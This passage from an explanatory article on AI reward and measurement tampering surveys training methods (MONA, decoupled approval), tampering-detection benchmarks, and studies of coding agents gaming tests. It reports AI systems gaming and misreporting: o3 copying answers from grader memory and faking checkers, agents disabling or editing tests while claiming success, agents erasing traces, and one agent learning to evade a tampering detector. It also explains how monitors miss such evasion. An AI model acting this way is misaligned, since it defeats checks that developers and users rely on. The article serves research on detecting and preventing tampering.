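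Heath replaced the perfect simulated overseer with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a move was to belong to intended behaviour and to tampering, and the difference between the estimates served as approval. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it pushed in a single box only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The result is almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that can barely push a box has little chance to tamper.

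More realistic tests would be more informative. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped to run some but had found it hard at the time to train language models over many steps. According to a reply in the comments on a blog post also titled *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, the core team has moved on to other work.

### Asking about a different action

MONA does not solve the problem of a single action corrupting its own approval. An older method, from *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), addresses this problem. It also trains agents on approval for one action at a time, but at each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training adjusts only the probability of the action it asked about.

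Suppose the supervisor gives honest work 1 point and tampering 0, but carrying out the tampering adds 10 points to whatever score the agent receives.

| Action carried out | Score if it asks about honest work | Score if it asks about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |

An agent that always asks about the action it carries out gets 1 point for honest work and 10 for tampering. If it chooses the action it asks about and the action it carries out independently, with equal chances, honest work averages 6 points and tampering averages 5. Tampering still inflates the scores, but by the same amount for both, so training favours honest work.

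In general, the agent receives δ(k) + c(a), where k is the action it asks about, a is the action it carries out, δ is the supervisor's true approval and c is the corruption. Because the agent draws a and k independently, c adds the same average amount for every k and can't change how the actions rank. This works only if the corruption affects every answer equally. If an action made the supervisor approve more of that action in particular, as the conspiracy videos did to Bob, decoupling would not remove the incentive.

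Uesato and colleagues tested the method with an agent whose task was to collect apples in the 3D world of *REALab*. This world has no secure channel for feedback. It stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. Moving one block corrupts the feedback for a single step, and moving the other corrupts it for the rest of the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

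| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector had worked well on an ordinary agent that wasn't trained against it, flagging 98% of that agent's episodes. But an agent penalized during training for detected tampering learned to avoid detection by moving the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

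Judging one action at a time removed most of the tampering even without decoupling. Agents trained this way no longer went looking for the blocks, but they still used any they came across on the way to an apple. Decoupling lowered the tampering rate to that of an agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. However, the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, and a human supervisor would be less reliable.

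### Holding the camera's view fixed

MONA limits the time horizon used in training. The method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, which scored plans as if the person were still standing on the riverside path, doesn't limit how far ahead the agent plans. Its score counts only effects that reach the goal along permitted causal paths. The method calculates this score in a simulation where the protected part of the world, the *delicate state*, is as it would have been if the agent had taken some default action, such as standing still.

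In Camera Dropbox, the developers could protect the camera's view. The simulation would move the boxes as planned but keep the view clear, so the episode would end as soon as the first box went in. If the tampering plan got its first box in on move 10, it would score 0.90, less than the honest route's 0.94, because blocking the camera would only waste moves.

Developers would need a good causal model and a list of what to protect. If they protected the view but forgot the camera's power cable, an agent could still gain by unplugging the camera. MONA doesn't need such a list, but it relies on an overseer's foresight at every step.

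### Who would clean the lens?

Suppose a dirty lens hides some of an AI's good work. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI has the same reason to clean the lens as to install a rigged camera, because both would improve its later readings. Camera Dropbox doesn't test this case, since a better camera could never earn the agent more points, but the way each method assigns reward suggests what would happen.

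| Training | Cleaning the lens | A better sensor that nobody understands | A rigged camera that the overseer believes is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Rewarded if readings rise | Rewarded if readings rise | Rewarded if readings rise |
| MONA | Rewarded if the overseer approves | Probably not rewarded | Rewarded |
| Decoupled approval | Rewarded if the supervisor approves | Probably not rewarded | Rewarded |
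| Path-specific objective that protects the camera | Not rewarded | Not rewarded | Not rewarded |

Developers using the path-specific objective could stop protecting the lens so that the AI got credit for cleaning it, but the AI would then also get credit for smearing it whenever a blurred picture helped.

Under MONA and decoupled approval, the AI has no reason to clean the lens for the sake of higher readings later, but an overseer who sees the point of cleaning it can still approve. These methods therefore allow upgrades that people understand, which is close to what Xu had in mind when he suggested leaving difficult upgrades to people. An overseer might understand more upgrades if the AI explained them first. Farquhar and colleagues would allow such explanations, but warn that they can make it easier for the AI to win approval dishonestly in a single step. For example, the AI might argue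 convincingly for a rigged camera.

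## Text benchmarks for detecting faked measurements

Under MONA, an AI can still win approval with one misleading action, so developers would also like to catch tampering when it happens. A model that predicts the readings may contain the information needed to do this. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to extract that information from language models. They used *measurement tampering* to mean subverting several measurements at once so that a failed outcome looks successful.

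### A theft that three measurements miss

Each item in the four datasets has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. In the dataset based on the diamond vault, the text is a short Python program and the vault is a list that contains a diamond. Code called the protector acts on the list first, and then a robber's code acts on it. Finally, the program measures the greatest shine and hardness of anything in the vault and prints a description of the contents.

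In one program, the protector adds a rock and rewrites two of the measuring functions. The robber then removes the diamond.

| Measurement | Why it looks good | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest shine | The rewritten function always returns a diamond's shine | Positive |
| Greatest hardness | The rock is as hard as a diamond | Positive |
| Printed contents | The rewritten function always lists a diamond | Positive |

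Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*. In a *real positive*, the protector might add a piece of shiny glass, which the robber takes instead of the diamond. All three measurements are then positive because the diamond is still there.

The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements from the program alone. They then tried to turn this predictor into a detector that separates real positives from fake ones, without labeling which were which.

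The *trusted set*, which serves as the clean set, contains only simple programs, in which the measurements always match the true outcome. In practice, such examples might come from early in training, when an AI still imitates people and people can follow what it does. The *untrusted set* also contains more complicated programs, some of which tamper. The researchers can use its measurements but not its true outcomes, so they don't know whether the diamond is there when all three measurements are positive. Of the 20,000 untrusted training programs, 40% were real positives, 10% were fake positives, 35% had only negative measurements, and 15% had measurements that disagreed.

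The other three datasets have the same structure.

| Dataset | Text | Measurements | How a positive can be fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated stories | An AI's plan to reach a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI plans to fool the auditor |
| Text properties | A passage and a list of conditional rules for rewriting it | Whether the new version contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other rules add these features when the rule in question doesn't apply |
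| Function correctness | A program, its purpose and some tests | The test results | The program passes the tests but is wrong |

GPT-4 wrote the stories and judged what the auditor would find and whether the AI would really make the money. The function dataset only loosely fits the word "tampering", because nothing interferes with the tests. In one item, a program that should add two numbers doubles the first instead. It passes because the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

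### Learning from fakes that half failed

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A probe trained only on the trusted set may learn to recognise either the diamond or three positive measurements. Either way, it gives the right answer on every trusted example, as the direct translator and the human simulator both did.

The most successful technique uses tampering attempts that failed to fake every measurement. Suppose the protector in the example had rewritten the two functions but not added the rock. The shine and contents measurements would still look good after the theft, but the hardness measurement would be negative. Someone who saw this disagreement could suspect tampering without knowing where the diamond is.

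Roger and colleagues therefore trained a probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. They left out untrusted examples whose measurements all agree, since those might be honest or completely faked. In the vault dataset, that leaves 5,000 trusted programs and about 3,000 untrusted ones. They hoped that the predictor represents a rewritten function similarly whether or not the rest of the trick succeeds. A probe that learned to detect half-failed tampering would then also detect complete tampering. The half-finished-plan test relies on the same weakness, but it requires someone to find the right steps to remove.

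They tried several other techniques, including a "dirtiness" probe that learns to separate trusted positives from all untrusted positives, real or fake, in the hope that the fakes look stranger than the real ones. Another technique removes the direction in the model's internal activity that best reflects whether all measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted set. Without that direction, the probe may have to rely on information about the diamond.

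*Exclusion fine-tuning* resembles Xu's common-cause test. The model learns to predict each individual measurement on every example, but on untrusted examples where every measurement is positive, it isn't trained on the combined prediction that all of them will be positive. This is meant to keep it from learning to connect several separate tricks to that combined prediction. The technique scored 0.89 on the vault data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler version without the extra training on individual measurements scored 0.90, so this reasoning probably doesn't explain the good result.

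### Scores on the four datasets

Each of these scores is an AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen real positive a better score than a randomly chosen fake one. The simplest baselines use the confidence of a model trained to predict the measurements. The researchers set a ceiling by training a probe on the true outcomes, which a real developer wouldn't have.

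*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2023 scores for the probe trained on disagreements as 0.95 on the vault and 0.86 on the stories. The table compares the techniques on all four datasets and shows how well the underlying models predicted whether all the measurements would be positive.

| Dataset | Predicting the measurements | Best technique | Compared with the simple baselines | Compared with the ceiling |
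|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond vault | 0.93 | Disagreement probe, 0.95 | Much better | Fairly close |
| Generated stories | 0.91 | Disagreement probe, 0.86 | Much better | Well below |
| Text properties | 0.75 | Disagreement probe | Better | Well below |
| Function correctness | 0.80 | None beat the baselines | No better | Well below |

The 2023 paper is inconsistent about the vault. Four techniques came close to the ceiling according to its summary, but none did according to its discussion of the results.

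The techniques may have failed on the last two datasets mainly because of the datasets themselves. Even without tampering, a faulty program often passes some tests and fails others, so disagreement between tests is not evidence of tampering. Rewritten passages can also have only some of the expected features by chance. Roger and colleagues consider both datasets less realistic for this reason, though they still expect their techniques to fail in some important real cases.

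A high AUROC can still mean many false alarms. If the scores for real and fake positives followed bell curves of equal width, a detector set to catch 95% of the fakes would also flag about 25% of real positives at an AUROC of 0.95, and about 55% at 0.86. The vault's training data has four real positives for every fake, so even at 0.95 about half the alarms would be false. Tampering might be much rarer in practice, which would make the share of false alarms higher.

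When Daniels and colleagues repeated two of the experiments, the same probe did better, scoring 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories. They suspect that small differences in how the predictors were trained explain the gap, and warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly. They also tested a method called ACE, which trains two classifiers to agree on trusted examples but disagree confidently on some untrusted ones. One may then learn to recognise the diamond while the other learns to recognise good measurements. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the vault, though it did less well on the stories. Because it used no untrusted measurements, it might help against an AI whose tampering never partly fails.

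### How the best probe can fail

Roger and colleagues found a serious weakness in the disagreement probe by adding a note to each story about whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe then stopped working, apparently because it had learned to predict whether the overseer would find evidence. Such a probe would miss a perfect fake, which leaves no evidence. Training a whole model to recognise disagreements, instead of adding a probe to the existing predictor, raised the score to between 0.90 and 0.95 in some versions.

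The note was artificial, but a capable predictor might work out for itself what an overseer would notice. An AI that plans its tampering carefully would also have reason to work this out.

The vault results were more encouraging about new tricks. The researchers left a quarter of the more complicated actions out of training, and the detectors did about as well on programs that used them. But people wrote all the actions in advance, and no AI was trying to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues' block-moving agent, which learned to tamper a little at a time, shows how much these limits can matter.

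Training an AI to produce good measurements could also reduce the supply of examples that the probe needs. If disagreements earn less reward, the AI will produce fewer of them, and the remaining tampering will mostly be complete. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering themselves. Developers could also train a version of the AI with a weaker penalty for disagreements and run it where its tampering would do little harm.

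### An easier problem, if the measurements exist

GPT-4 could say whether the AI in these stories would make its profit, without the need for a probe. But Roger and colleagues expect asking the model to fail when it understands a situation better than people do. Asked about a diamond, it may act as a human simulator, giving the answer a person would believe, because its training text contains many examples of human beliefs and none that required superhuman understanding.

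Roger and colleagues argue that detecting measurement tampering is easier than eliciting latent knowledge in general, because tampering provides the clues that the half-finished-plan test and the common-cause test rely on, while other hidden knowledge may not. They call this view speculative, since some kinds of tampering might fail without leaving a trace.

Roger and colleagues also think the special case covers much of what overseers need. If an AI runs a power plant, the most likely problems are concrete and show up quickly, such as the AI trading electricity instead of generating it, or hacking the meters. An overseer with enough good measurements would only need to know that the AI hadn't tampered with them. They claim that a working detector would let overseers answer nearly all such concrete questions, if rare mistakes are acceptable.

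Critics reply that for many of the most important tasks, nobody can build robust, sufficiently redundant measurements. Roger and colleagues concede part of this. If people can recognise good AI safety research only after it has solved the whole problem, an AI could do poor research for years without tampering with any sensors. Their approach also works only for consequences that appear soon, perhaps within a week. If one action could cause a catastrophe, measuring its effects afterwards is too late, so the overseer would have to rely on predicted measurements.

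This makes the claim convincing for the power plant but not for research. The benchmarks can't show how many tasks are like the power plant and how many are like research, because all four datasets start with measurements that are reliable unless something interferes with them.

Measurement tampering detection is also a special case of *weak-to-strong generalisation*, the problem of training a strong model well under a supervisor that understands less than it does. OpenAI researchers studied the general problem in 2023 by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. A weak supervisor can make any kind of honest mistake, but in measurement tampering the measurements would be good enough if nobody interfered, so a detector only has to find interference.

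One technique from the OpenAI study rewards the strong model for being confident, in the hope that the model represents the truth more prominently than its supervisor's mistakes. This helped on some tasks but not reliably. It may be less suitable for detecting tampering, because a model trained to predict measurements will also represent the faked ones prominently.

### Alice, Bob and thirty other names

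*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tests a different kind of detector on models that switch between two ways of answering. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a question included the name Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it included the name Bob. Subjects included arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so either method can produce the same output. The experiments don't involve sensors.

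The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions answered in Alice's way, then had to separate Alice's answers from Bob's on hard questions. EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiments, noticed that a detector could get a perfect score in the original version by spotting the name, so it used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names that weren't in the trusted data. For Mistral, this made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task but one.

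The table gives the average score across detectors for four tasks, with the best detector's score in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

No detector worked well across all models and tasks. The population scores are hard to interpret because the correct answer under Alice's name was always "true" on easy questions and never "true" on hard ones. The detectors failed more clearly on sentiment, where Llama had learned to behave very differently for the two characters, but the average detector still did little better than chance.

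The best detector averaged 0.94 across tasks on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. It had access to unlabelled examples from the test, which a developer wouldn't have the first time an AI tampered. Without those examples, the best averages were 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama.

The best detector on Mistral scored 0.93 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, against 0.96 where their answers differ. This is the most relevant result for sensor tampering, because the detector must have responded to something other than a wrong answer, as a detector of faked readings would need to. That could be Bob's method or a trace of what the Bob-like names have in common.

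### Detectors from 2026

Newer detectors do better, but on easier targets. The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* checks whether a new output depends on the same parameters as outputs in trusted cases.

In one test, the researchers trained a model to give a hostile reply whenever a user's biography showed they were a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98, while four older detectors that read internal activity scored between 0.45 and 0.76. The new method also scored 1.00 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, while the best of the four scored 0.91.

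However, anyone reading a hostile reply can see that something is wrong, whereas a predictor gives the same output whether it forecasts a faked picture or a real diamond. The researchers also applied the method to quirky models, where it separated examples by character as well as by answer, which is closer to what the vault requires. The method takes more computing power than older ones, so they suggest using it to check cases that a less demanding detector has already flagged.

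*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses a causal graph of the variables involved to decide whether a measurement went wrong or the process behind it changed. In the cold store, a broken thermometer might show a high temperature while the food stays fresh, but if the refrigeration had failed, the food would spoil too. The method uses patterns like these to tell the two cases apart. An AI that tampered with every related measurement could reproduce the pattern of a real change, so the approach seems better suited to detecting accidental errors than thorough fakes.

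### Where are the honest upgrades?

None of these benchmarks tests a detector on honest sensor upgrades. The hard questions under Alice's name test whether a detector flags a familiar method when it is applied to unfamiliar problems, much like Xu's example of adding larger numbers. Some of the stories describe honest plans that sound like tampering because the AI makes its money through hacking or forgery. But neither case involves improving the instruments used to judge the result.

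The vault's test data omits programs in which the diamond was safe and all the measurements were positive, but at least one would have been positive without the diamond. Roger and colleagues removed these programs, which made up half of the data they generated, because a detector can remove the incentive to tamper whether it flags them or accepts them. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the scores therefore don't show how often a detector would reject a good outcome because something had also changed a sensor.

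Wang and colleagues' audit of self-improving systems comes closest, because it paired each planted case of tampering with a similar harmless edit. But harmless edits don't necessarily make a measurement more accurate, and the auditors read the code instead of examining a model's internals.

Researchers could add upgrades to the vault fairly easily. For example, a program might cover the diamond with a cloth that hides its shine from the measuring function, and the protector could rewrite that function to look under the cloth. In a matching fake, the protector would rewrite the function to always return a diamond's shine.

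The disagreement probe might well mistake a repair for tampering. If the cloth also hid the diamond from the hardness measurement, repairing only the shine measurement would make the two measurements disagree. Training would then treat the repair as an example of tampering.

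## Coding agents that change the tests

A *coding agent* is a language model that can edit files and run commands, so it can work on a program for hours with little supervision. Developers usually judge the result with a *test suite*, a set of checks that each run part of the program and compare the output with the expected answer. The suite is the sensor, and the underlying state it is meant to measure is whether the program does what its users need. According to *SpecBench* (2026), agents now produce more code than any developer can review, so oversight comes to depend on the tests alone.

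Tests are ordinary files that an agent can usually edit. They are often stored beside the program, whereas the camera in the vault was a separate device. An agent can raise its score by fixing the program, by repairing a faulty test, or by making a valid test pass without fixing the program.

### Changing 29 to 28

Suppose a program gives the number of days in February. Every fourth year is a leap year, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. February therefore had 28 days in 1900 and 29 in 2000. The programmer forgot the rule about 400, so the program returns 28 for both years. The person who wrote the tests forgot the whole exception for years divisible by 100, so the tests require 29 for both.

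| Year | Right answer | Program's answer | Answer the test expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 28 | 28 | 28 | Pass |
| 2024 | 29 | 29 | 29 | Pass |
| 1900 | 28 | 28 | 29 | Fail, because the test is wrong |
| 2000 | 29 | 28 | 29 | Fail, because the program is wrong |

The program passes two of the four tests. An agent could raise that to three by adding the missing rule, which fixes the program. It could also change 29 to 28 in the test for 1900, which is a sensor upgrade, or in the test for 2000, which is tampering. Both test edits raise the score by the same amount, and a reviewer can tell them apart only by knowing which years were leap years.

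Anyone can check a date against a calendar, but the written specification for real software is often vague, and the tests may be the most exact description of what the program should do.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) defines "test-oracle tampering" as changing whatever developers use to judge correctness, including tests and expected outputs. Both changes from 29 to 28 would count. So does a case the paper records, in which an agent acknowledged a rule against modifying tests and then created a new test file to run. This arguably broke the rule, but a new file doesn't make any existing test easier to pass.

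### Scores that were too good

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear cases of faking when it tested OpenAI's o3. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics card. Its code searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the grader needed to time the program properly. In another task, o3 replaced the function that checked solutions with one that always reported success.

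METR found such cases by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model flag suspicious runs for people to review. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs in HCAST, a set of software tasks. It cheated in more than 30% of runs in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, including every run of one task. Cheating may have been more common in RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function, and the tasks may also have been harder. People METR paid to attempt its tasks had a financial reason to cheat, but METR knew of only one who had done anything similar.

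After o3 planned the graphics card trick, the researchers asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably defended what it had done. An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that the model was representing the user's wishes while it cheated, since it might have judged the plan afresh when asked.

What an agent writes before it acts is better evidence, and such statements occur in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. Another agent, asked to update a set of tests, deleted one that kept failing and reported that it had converted the tests successfully. Around 2% of sessions included severe cases of misrepresenting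 success, and around 2% included severe cases of evading a monitor.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes cheating easier to count by giving coding agents tests they can't pass honestly. It takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and makes the tests contradict the written specification. The "one-off" version changes a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original check and adds a contradictory one, so no ordinary program can satisfy both. The instructions tell agents to follow the specification, to stop and explain if a test is flawed, and never to modify the tests. An agent that passes has therefore almost certainly disobeyed the instructions.

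Each version had 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which uses bugs in large open-source projects, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, which uses short, self-contained problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time in the one-off version and 54% in the conflicting one. Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 cheated on about half of the conflicting tasks. On the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

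Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, many of which didn't change the test files. GPT-5 once wrapped a value in an object that was equal to any text it was compared with, so the program could pass two tests that required different words. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted its own calls and returned a different answer on the second call.

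In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 corrected a faulty test. The test wrongly required two references to the same thing to be different, so the model removed the word "not" and added a comment explaining why. The corrected test was a better sensor than the one Zhong and colleagues had supplied, but they counted the edit as cheating because they had forbidden it.

That is reasonable for a measure of disobedience, but it means the cheating rate doesn't measure how often agents fake readings. An agent that undoes the researchers' change counts as cheating, just like one that breaks the program to satisfy a bad test. The distinction matters less for GPT-5's 76%, because on the one-off SWE-bench tasks OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases into the program, which repairs nothing. Claude models mostly edited tests on those tasks. Some of those edits may well have been repairs, but the researchers'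 categories don't separate repairs from other test edits.

### Rates in 2026

Anthropic has reported results on impossible coding tasks in its system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. The figures below come from *Reward Hacking*, which summarises the card for Claude Mythos Preview, and from All Things How, which covers Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Cheating by default | Cheating when told not to |
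|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, so each may be based on as few as 40 attempts. The default rates barely improved, but the later models responded much more to an instruction.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, reports rates of cheating during training. On a large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 cheated and earned reward for it in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, a classifier flagged attempts to cheat far more often, in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes depending on the model. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Anthropic cautions that whether an attempt is bad often depends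 on the context.

These rates cover looking for answers or hidden tests outside the task's materials. Copying an answer differs from altering a test, though either can let an agent pass without doing the work. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every model tried to recover the answer to hard tasks, even when the files were read-only and there was no answer to find.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen did worse. On new tasks of this kind, Mythos 5.1 showed behaviour resembling reward hacking about 15% of the time. When Anthropic audited its training environments for computer use, it found that around half either rewarded hacking or left an opening for it. It had checked some of them with older models that weren't capable enough to find the openings.

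A few environments had accidentally rewarded guessing passwords, and the habit spread to environments that had never rewarded it. An Anthropic study from November 2025 had already reported that a model which learned to cheat on programming tests went on to misbehave in other ways.

OpenAI says some of its own agents altered evaluation settings in July 2026. It has since tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. Both measures cover much more than test editing.

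Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found the opposite trend among somewhat older models. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate on one benchmark fell from 91% to 82% under a stricter setup, and these drops were generally larger for newer models, though GPT models didn't show the same increase. The findings concern different models and tests, so both could be right.

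### What a reviewer would notice

A reviewer can easily find most of the test edits in these studies, such as a deleted test or an altered answer, by comparing the test files before and after the agent's work. According to METR, o3 described its tricks in its output, and the programs it produced usually failed in obvious ways. The vault's owner had no such signs of tampering, because every picture looked right and nobody could follow the plan.

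This evidence is unavoidably biased because researchers can count only the cheating they recognise. In one set of runs from an older model, METR's two methods for finding suspicious runs each missed cheating that the other caught.

Someone also has to review the code, and with this much of it the reviewer will often be another model. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read transcripts of successful cheating. The models caught 86–89% of it on the short problems but only 42–65% on the large projects. One agent that fooled the monitor was supposed to stop a database tool from relying on outdated option names. The impossible test required the outdated name to take priority, and the agent complied, explaining that this preserved compatibility with older software. The monitor could see the code but accepted the explanation, so an agent's account of its work can also mislead a reviewer.

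Agents have occasionally tried to remove evidence of what they did. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* recounts a METR test in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase the traces of how it had reached its answer.

Developers can hide some tests from the agent, much as Christiano imagined holding out some of the vault's sensors. *SpecBench* gives agents tests that check each feature separately, then scores the finished program on hidden tests that combine the same features. All the leading agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only stored answers to the visible tests. A gap alone doesn't prove cheating, because an honest programmer can also get each feature working and then find that they fail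 together.

Hidden tests may lose some of their value as agents learn to expect them. Early in its reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its long coding episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention one. Anthropic doesn't think most such remarks lead to cheating. Still, this behavior resembles that of the model Christiano worries about, which allows for the possibility of another sensor whenever it is in doubt.

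### Asking an agent not to

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to cheat, but this works very unevenly. METR added various warnings to one task, such as telling o3 to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The warnings made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, though METR thought the model could probably detect that the story was contrived.

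The instructions in *ImpossibleBench* did more, at least on short problems. The table shows how often agents cheated on the conflicting tasks.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
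| Option to stop and call for a person | Large projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | Large projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strictest prompt told agents to stop if they found a flawed test and not to adapt the code to it. It may have worked better than METR's warnings partly because it was more specific than "don't cheat", though the tasks were also very different.

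Developers could instead train a model against a monitor, penalising it whenever the monitor catches it cheating. METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor can't see. Uesato and colleagues' block-moving agent had learned this kind of cheating. METR prefers to use the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring code and then repair them. This removes opportunities to cheat without teaching the model to hide its cheating, but somebody has to find each weakness first.

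### When the test is wrong

Locking the test files prevents both kinds of edit. In *ImpossibleBench*, read-only tests preserved agents' performance on honest tasks and were particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Read-only tests didn't stop agents from writing special cases or redefining what counts as equal. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but agents then did worse on honest tasks because they could no longer get useful information from the tests.

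A locked test that is wrong also stays wrong. In the calendar example, a correct program passes only three of the four tests, because the test for 1900 still expects 29. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes all four, but it gives the wrong answer for three years in every 400. The program the agent started with was wrong for only one. If developers choose by the score, they will replace their program with a worse one, because the lock that prevents tampering also keeps the agent from correcting the test.

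An agent that can't edit a test can still report it to a person, and giving agents this option is promising. It sharply lowered cheating by OpenAI's models with little loss on honest tasks, although it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. It also lets people decide whether to change the sensor, in this case the test, which is roughly the arrangement Xu suggested for better cameras. People still have to check whether a reported test is wrong, for example by working out whether 1900 was a leap year, and an agent could report a sound test as faulty.

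Whether agents report a defective test or get around it may depend on what they have seen others do. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School in which coding agents encountered a defective test. They were forbidden to get around it but allowed to report it. In one experiment, 94% of agents that had seen the grading system accept a colleague's shortcut broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, identifying the defective test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut.

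Vaid also added an AI reviewer that rejected almost every improper solution, but 59 of 172 agents still broke the rule. Warnings from agents that had followed the rules helped limit the spread of rule-breaking in larger groups.
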